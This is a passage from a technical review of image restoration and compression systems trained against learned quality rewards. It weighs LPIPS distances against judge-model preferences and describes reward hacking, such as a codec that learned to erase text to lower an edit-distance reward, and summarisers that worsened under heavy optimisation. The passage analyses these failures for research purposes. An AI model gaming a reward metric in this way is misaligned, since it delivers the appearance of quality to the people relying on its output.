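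*Restore-R1* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use the undamaged original. Given a damaged photograph, its program chooses one tool after another from a library of existing tools for removing blur, noise, rain and other damage. The reward for each step is the rise in DeQA-Score, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, apart from a slight discount for later steps.

As the program applied more tools, the no-reference scores kept rising while the full-reference scores gradually fell. On photographs with two kinds of damage, the program reached a DeQA-Score of 3.66, against 3.42 for AgenticIR, which was trained with labelled data. But its PSNR was 1.4 decibels lower than AgenticIR's, and its LPIPS distance was higher, at 0.365 against 0.306.

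Lu and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to the perception–distortion trade-off, but over-optimising DeQA-Score would produce the same trends. The trade-off theorem requires a method to sacrifice perceptual quality or fidelity only when it can't improve both, and nothing shows that this program had reached that limit. Human ratings after each step could distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only metrics. The program can only apply the tools, though, so it can't build up the nearly invisible pixel patterns that produce misleading LPIPS scores.

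### Comparisons or a fitted distance

The best argument for training on comparisons is that they can use the system's current output. VLIC's judge continually evaluates new decodings, while LPIPS still relies on judgements from 2018. The judge also doesn't have to be differentiable, so developers can change the criterion by changing the query instead of collecting new ratings and fitting a new distance. Sargent and colleagues add that the judge should improve as general models improve.

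They also object that a network optimised directly on a fitted distance can exploit changes the distance doesn't measure. Choosing between decoder samples provides no gradient towards such changes. But as the text-to-image experiments showed, removing the gradient doesn't prevent reward hacking, and repeated selection can still amplify a judge's mistakes.

Comparisons also provide little information for the computation they require. For a 256×256 image, LPIPS gives a gradient with 196,608 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, by running a small network. VLIC's judge needs six long answers from a large model to produce one preference, which carries at most one bit of information. That preference becomes less reliable as the codec improves and its decodings become more alike. More votes reduce random errors but can't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

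So far, preference comparisons have supplemented fitted distances rather than replaced them. VLIC uses LPIPS in its initial training and again to check the judge. The small Elo gains suggest that where either would do, LPIPS is usually the better choice because it takes less compute. The judge makes more sense for criteria that LPIPS handles badly, such as whether a word still reads correctly.

### Does the reference limit reward hacking?

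An attempt to use that advantage produced the clearest case of reward hacking in these experiments. Sargent and colleagues had the judge read the text in the original and decoded pictures, and rewarded a small edit distance, which is the number of letters to add, remove or change to turn one text into the other. The codec learned to blot out the text. If a sign that says STOP is decoded as SLQPERR, the edit distance is 5, but a blank sign has a distance of only 4. The original defined the right target, since perfect text would have scored best, at zero, but blank text was easier to reach in training and the codec got stuck there.

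A reference therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, even when the correct picture gets the best possible score. How the reference is used in training also matters. In Song and colleagues' ablation, the output still drifted when the judge was given the low-resolution input, but an LPIPS penalty against the original stopped the drift. A judge can penalise only the departures it detects, whereas a distance such as LPIPS rises automatically with most visible departures. VLIC and IRPO go further by keeping an ordinary reconstruction loss throughout training.

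Nearly all of this evidence comes from other metrics, which have their own errors. A rise in LPIPS shows that a picture has moved away from the original, but it may also look better. An LPIPS penalty would then discourage the improvement, which is acceptable in a codec but less so in a program meant to repair poor photographs.

The human evidence, which consists of VLIC's Elo ratings and the volunteers' choices for RefReward-SR, favours the version trained with the new reward in both cases. Neither shows the decline that people saw in Stable Diffusion 3 after training on PickScore. But RefReward-SR's training lasted at most 180 steps, and VLIC's used a very low learning rate. Light optimisation also improved OpenAI's summarisers before heavier optimisation made them worse. None of these five projects ran the experiment needed to find out whether a reference prevents that later decline. Researchers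 would have to train one model with several strengths of LPIPS penalty, save versions throughout training, and ask people to rate each version for both faithfulness and appearance.
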